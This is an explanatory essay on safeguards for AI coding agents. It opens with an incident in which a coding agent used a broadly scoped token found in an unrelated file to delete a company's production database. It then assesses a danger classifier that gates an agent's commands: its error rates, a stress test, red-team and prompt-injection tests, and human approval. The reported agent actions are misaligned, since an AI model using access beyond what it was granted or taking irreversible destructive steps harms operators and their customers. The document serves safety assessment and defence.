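In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post written before the data was recovered. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system. When a login credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

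To do this, it needed an access token, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete production data. Railway's programming interface deleted the volume at once, without requiring confirmation. This erased the live database and the volume's backups. The newest other backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental firms no longer had any record of. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

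The agent itself misjudged the action, and its environment allowed that mistake to delete a database. The reports describe no separate danger classifier that checked the command and labelled it safe. Crane says two safeguards, Cursor's built-in instructions and the project's own rules, failed together. Both were text that the same model had to follow, so a single lapse defeated both. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That fits the events, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action.

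Railway recovered PocketOS's data, as Crane announced on 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the recovery was apparently complete. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back and explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. These accounts supersede two earlier reports. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, wrote that the months of data since the old backup were permanently gone, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover them.

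PocketOS could not have counted on this. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same call and asked for help (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but deletions through the programming interface skipped this delay. Anyone who made the call already faced this danger, whether or not they used an AI agent.

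### Making actions reversible

Several ordinary precautions could each have prevented the loss or made it much smaller:

| Precaution | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| A token limited to web domains | Railway rejects the deletion |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | Crane, who alerted Railway within ten minutes, cancels it |
| Daily backups that the token cannot delete | PocketOS loses at most a day of bookings |

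Limited permissions reduce K because the agent can't carry out the dangerous action. They work only if the agent has no access to a token with broader permissions. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full permissions, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the website didn't make the choice clear. Either way, a powerful token was in a file that the agent could read. Engineers can search an agent's machine for such tokens before starting the agent.

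Delays reduce q because they give people time to notice a mistake. If people notice 99 out of 100 wrong deletions within 48 hours, the delay prevents as much permanent loss as cutting the classifier's miss rate to a hundredth. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to every deletion and also delays deleting the backups. The agent must not have permission to shorten the delay. Delays do little against errors that may go unnoticed for weeks, such as slightly wrong prices.

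Backups cover some of those cases if they go back far enough and a mistake in the live system can't reach them. Engineers also need to know which accidents a backup covers. In another Railway support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had deleted data with a command inside the database and asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply was that the two cases were very different, because Railway's snapshot protected against deleting a whole volume. Engineers can only be sure what a backup covers by deleting a test database in each of these ways and trying to restore it.

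Staged release limits how many machines a bad update can affect. The operator might install a new classifier on one cart in ten and wait before updating the rest. This quickly exposes frequent faults, such as constant false alarms, but it exposes misses slowly because dangers are rare. The whole fleet meets about eight a month, so a tenth of it meets fewer than one. Even if the new version missed half of all dangers, the operator would have to wait about seven months for a 95% chance of seeing a miss. The operator can find misses faster by replaying recorded dangers through the new version before any cart uses it.

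Physical injuries often can't be undone, so engineers have to reduce the harm a mistake causes. At 1 m/s, a cart has a sixteenth of the energy it has at 4 m/s and needs only 33 cm to stop. If it has a soft front bumper that can compress by 35 cm, with a switch that triggers the brakes on first contact, the hard frame stops before it reaches the person, even if the camera system has misclassified the person's arm as film. The operator could therefore limit carts to 1 m/s wherever people work and allow 4 m/s only in closed lanes.

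## A worked assessment: the command classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask the developer before most of these actions. In "auto mode", a danger classifier decides whether to allow them, instead of the developer. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283.

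Anthropic has published the classifier's design and several of its error rates, and outside researchers have tested it, so an assessor can ask most of the same questions about it as about the carts' classifier.

### What counts as dangerous

A cart's action is dangerous if it leads to a collision, regardless of what anyone agreed to, but whether a coding agent's command is dangerous can depend on what the user authorised. For example, deleting a branch (a separate line of work in a project's history) is routine if the user named that branch, but harmful if the agent guessed which one the user meant. The classifier therefore has to account for both what a command would do and whether the user authorised it.

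Anthropic explained in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, that the first version had more than twenty rules for what to block. They fell into four groups:

- destroying data for good, or sending internal data outside
- weakening security, for example by switching off logs
- relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unknown source
- skipping a review or changing things that other people depend on, such as a live service

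Anthropic has since added many rules. A user can override most of them, but only with a specific request. For example, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history, but asking for that force-push does. Sending confidential data outside is one of the few actions that no request can authorise in auto mode.

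The rules came partly from Anthropic's own accidents. Its agents had deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. In each case the agent was pursuing the user's goal but took a step the user had not approved. The PocketOS agent, which ran in another company's product, made the same kind of mistake when it used a token it had found.

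### Which actions reach the classifier

Most actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode allows these without a check:

- actions that only read, such as searching files
- actions that match a narrow rule the user has set, such as permission to run one particular test command
- most edits to files inside the project, because the developer can review them and undo them with version control

The classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* says the classifier now also checks edits to certain sensitive settings files inside the project.

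The classifier is a language model. It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions the agent proposes, except simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, because an agent could persuade it that a deletion was safe. Anthropic also removes the results of earlier commands, since a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. Without this information, the classifier often can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job or invented it. But when Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on real dangerous actions.

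### How the second stage traded misses for false alarms

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it raises an alarm, the second stage examines the same action again and reasons about it step by step before deciding. Anthropic measured the error rates of both arrangements in March 2026:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real dangerous actions | Misses on 1,000 artificial data leaks |
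|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only the first stage's alarms, so it can only confirm or cancel them. If nearly all of the 10,000 actions were harmless, it cancelled about 810 of roughly 850 false alarms, or 95%. It also cancelled about 11% of the alarms on real dangerous actions, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

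Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on the base rate of dangerous actions and on how much harm a miss does. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms and adds about one miss. It is therefore worthwhile only if an average miss does less harm than about 800 false alarms. After a block, the agent normally looks for another way to do the task. If that takes ten seconds, 800 false alarms waste a little over two hours of computer time. Losing a scratch file does far less harm than that, but losing a production database does far more.

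False alarms also interrupt people. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run. With the first stage alone, false alarms would reach the 20-block limit after about 235 actions on average, compared with 5,000 with both stages. Users who are interrupted that often may switch the checks off, and Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive sessions started with them off.

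### What 52 cases can show

A miss rate of 17% is nine misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the 95% range runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The false alarm rate was measured on 10,000 actions, so its range is much narrower, about 0.3% to 0.5%.

The 52 cases were hard to collect because Claude had to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and then either an Anthropic employee had to refuse it or somebody had to flag it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier also tends to overlook those, its real miss rate is higher than 17%. Both sets of real actions came from Anthropic staff, whose habits may differ from those of other users.

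In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Training it to recognise more kinds of dangerous command would prevent few of these errors. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

These figures describe the March 2026 version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, with more rules and some extra information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. It may well miss fewer dangerous commands now, but confirming that requires a new measurement.

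### The stress test with ambiguous instructions

The first independent test gave a much worse result. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk was not. The requests covered four maintenance tasks: cleaning up branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing old files. They then judged each of the 253 agent actions that changed something.

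Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions, with a 95% range of 73.8% to 87.4%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* lists the counts behind this figure, and together with the percentages in the study they show where the misses arose:

| | Unsafe, allowed | Unsafe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Safe, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the classifier (160 actions) | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 |
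| Never reached it (93 actions) | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |

The classifier did not check 93 of the actions (36.8%) because they were edits to files inside the project, which Anthropic had exempted. Some of these edits had the same effect as a dangerous command. The exemption explains only part of the result, because the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check. If it had checked every edit with the same miss rate, about 100 of the 142 unsafe actions would still have got through, instead of 115.

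The classifier also raised false alarms on 31.9% of the safe actions it judged. Across all safe actions, the false alarm rate rose with the stakes, from 9.2% for low-risk development work to 34.8% for important shared systems.

### Why the rates differ so much

The 17% and the 81% can both be right. They are averages, so each depends on how many hard cases its test contains. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of dangerous actions after a clear instruction and 81% after an ambiguous one. If a tenth of the dangerous actions follow ambiguous instructions, the overall miss rate is

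0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 81% ≈ 17%

If half of the instructions are ambiguous, the miss rate is about 46%, and in a test with only ambiguous instructions it is 81%. The classifier is the same in each case. Ji and colleagues also attribute the gap to the difference in workload and do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's.

The tests also used different definitions of an unsafe action. Anthropic's set contained actions that an employee or a later review had objected to. Ji and colleagues set the correct boundary for each task in advance, then had a language model judge the actions against it and people check its verdicts. An employee might not have objected to some of the actions judged unsafe this way.

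The more useful rate for a team is the one from the test that more closely resembles its own work. Averaging the two would be meaningless, because no team's work is an even mix of Anthropic's records and the stress test. The 17% is probably the better guide if the team's developers give exact instructions in their own projects, but they should expect something closer to 81% if they tell the agent to "tidy up" a system that other teams share.

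### Tests after the hardening

Anthropic later had the safety research company Apollo Research test the classifier for two weeks by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate over all the attacks, old and new, fell from 12% to 7%.

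Because the 7% includes attacks that the engineers had already studied, it is probably a little flattering. The unseen attacks are better evidence. On those, the classifier caught about half of what it had missed before, and it newly missed about 2% of what it had caught. If it had started at 12% on these attacks too, it would have ended at

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 8%

So the improvement seems to have carried over to new attacks. These figures don't show that the miss rate fell from 17% to 7%, because the 17% was measured on real actions. Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the miss rate in real use.

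Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. The attempts consisted of ten tries at each of 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 separate cases would be. They also show little about the classifier, because even without it, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the newest models.

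In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 682 programming tasks that could easily lead to harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks, compared with 19.7% when the same agent ran without an approval system. The classifier seems to have helped only modestly. However, the test ran the classifier on a different company's model, so it shows what the design can do with that model, not how the product performs. The two figures also came from different programs for running the agent, which may explain some of the difference.

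Their alternative may reduce misses by checking what a command does before its changes reach the project. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, gives a language model a report of what changed, and discards the changes if the model rejects them. When this check replaced the built-in classifier, with the same agent and judging model, the share of tasks with harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The copy has no network access, because nobody can take back data that has left the machine.

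### Comparison with human approval

The classifier replaces a person who clicks "approve", so the assessor also needs that person's miss rate. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in its August figures. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it recruited through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures are enough to fill in the whole table:

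| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Using both the human check and the classifier would have left 110 misses (10.4% of the commands), compared with 910 for the human check alone and 116 (11.0%) for the classifier alone. Adding the human check to the classifier would therefore have prevented only six misses.

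The human check adds so little mainly because the testers caught so few commands. Even if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught only about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, leaving 100. They caught six. Their catch rate was 14.6% for commands the classifier blocked and 5.2% for those it allowed, so they tended to miss the same commands it did. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance if the commands were all different, but it is weaker evidence if many testers received the same few commands.

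The setting was artificial in ways that probably made people look worse. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about dangerous commands. A developer whose own customer database was at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, the test commands were clearly dangerous, while many real ones are dangerous only because of what the user did or did not authorise. Using clearly dangerous commands also favours the classifier, since most of its mistakes in March were about consent.

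The experiment also measured people approving one request after another. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change. The fall from 116 to 110 therefore doesn't show how much a reviewer who saw only two or three important commands a day would add.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates of harm in ordinary use.

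Almost all the evidence for the classifier comes from its maker or from tests its maker commissioned. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation.

### Where the remaining risk is tolerable

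None of these miss rates is low enough to rely on when one mistake would be a catastrophe. Suppose a team's agent attempts ten dangerous actions a year. With a miss rate of 17%, the chance that at least one gets through is 84%. Whether the team can accept this depends on q, the probability that a miss causes serious and permanent loss. The values of q below are illustrative.

| Where the agent works | q | Yearly risk at 7% misses | At 17% | At 81% |
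|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy of a project, with backups elsewhere | 1 in 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Developer's own computer, with some company passwords | 1 in 20 | 3% | 8% | 34% |
| Production system without protected backups | 1 in 2 | 30% | 59% | 99% |

Where the agent runs affects the risk more than which test's miss rate the assessor accepts. Running it in the isolated copy is less risky, even at the highest miss rate, than running it on the developer's computer at the lowest.

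For everyday programming in an isolated copy, auto mode is a reasonable choice. It is much safer than turning the checks off and, on present evidence, probably safer than approving hundreds of commands by hand. As in the PocketOS case, the backups need to be out of the agent's reach. TechRadar's *I broke something* describes how a developer lost 48,218 files, and the stored history needed to restore them, when a Claude Code agent cleaned up a test folder. A recent copy on another server would have saved most of that work, whichever permission mode was on.

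On a developer's own computer, the answer depends on what the agent can reach. Backups don't help against leaks, so an agent that can read confidential files also needs limits on where it can send data. Anthropic writes that it has put the most engineering effort into this kind of access limit.

The classifier should not be the last safeguard for production systems. It would need a miss rate of about 0.2% to keep the yearly risk in the bottom row within 1%, but the lowest miss rate in any of the tests on dangerous actions was 5.7%. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When it made auto mode the default in August, it still recommended that users review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

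This advice is compatible with Anthropic's experiment, in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands. The testers were clicking through routine requests, and people look more closely when a decision seems important. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. A team can make careful review more likely by saving it for a few important actions. Anthropic's settings let a team always require a person's approval for certain commands while auto mode handles the rest.

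For commands that must never run, the team can add a deny rule, which blocks matching commands before the classifier judges them.
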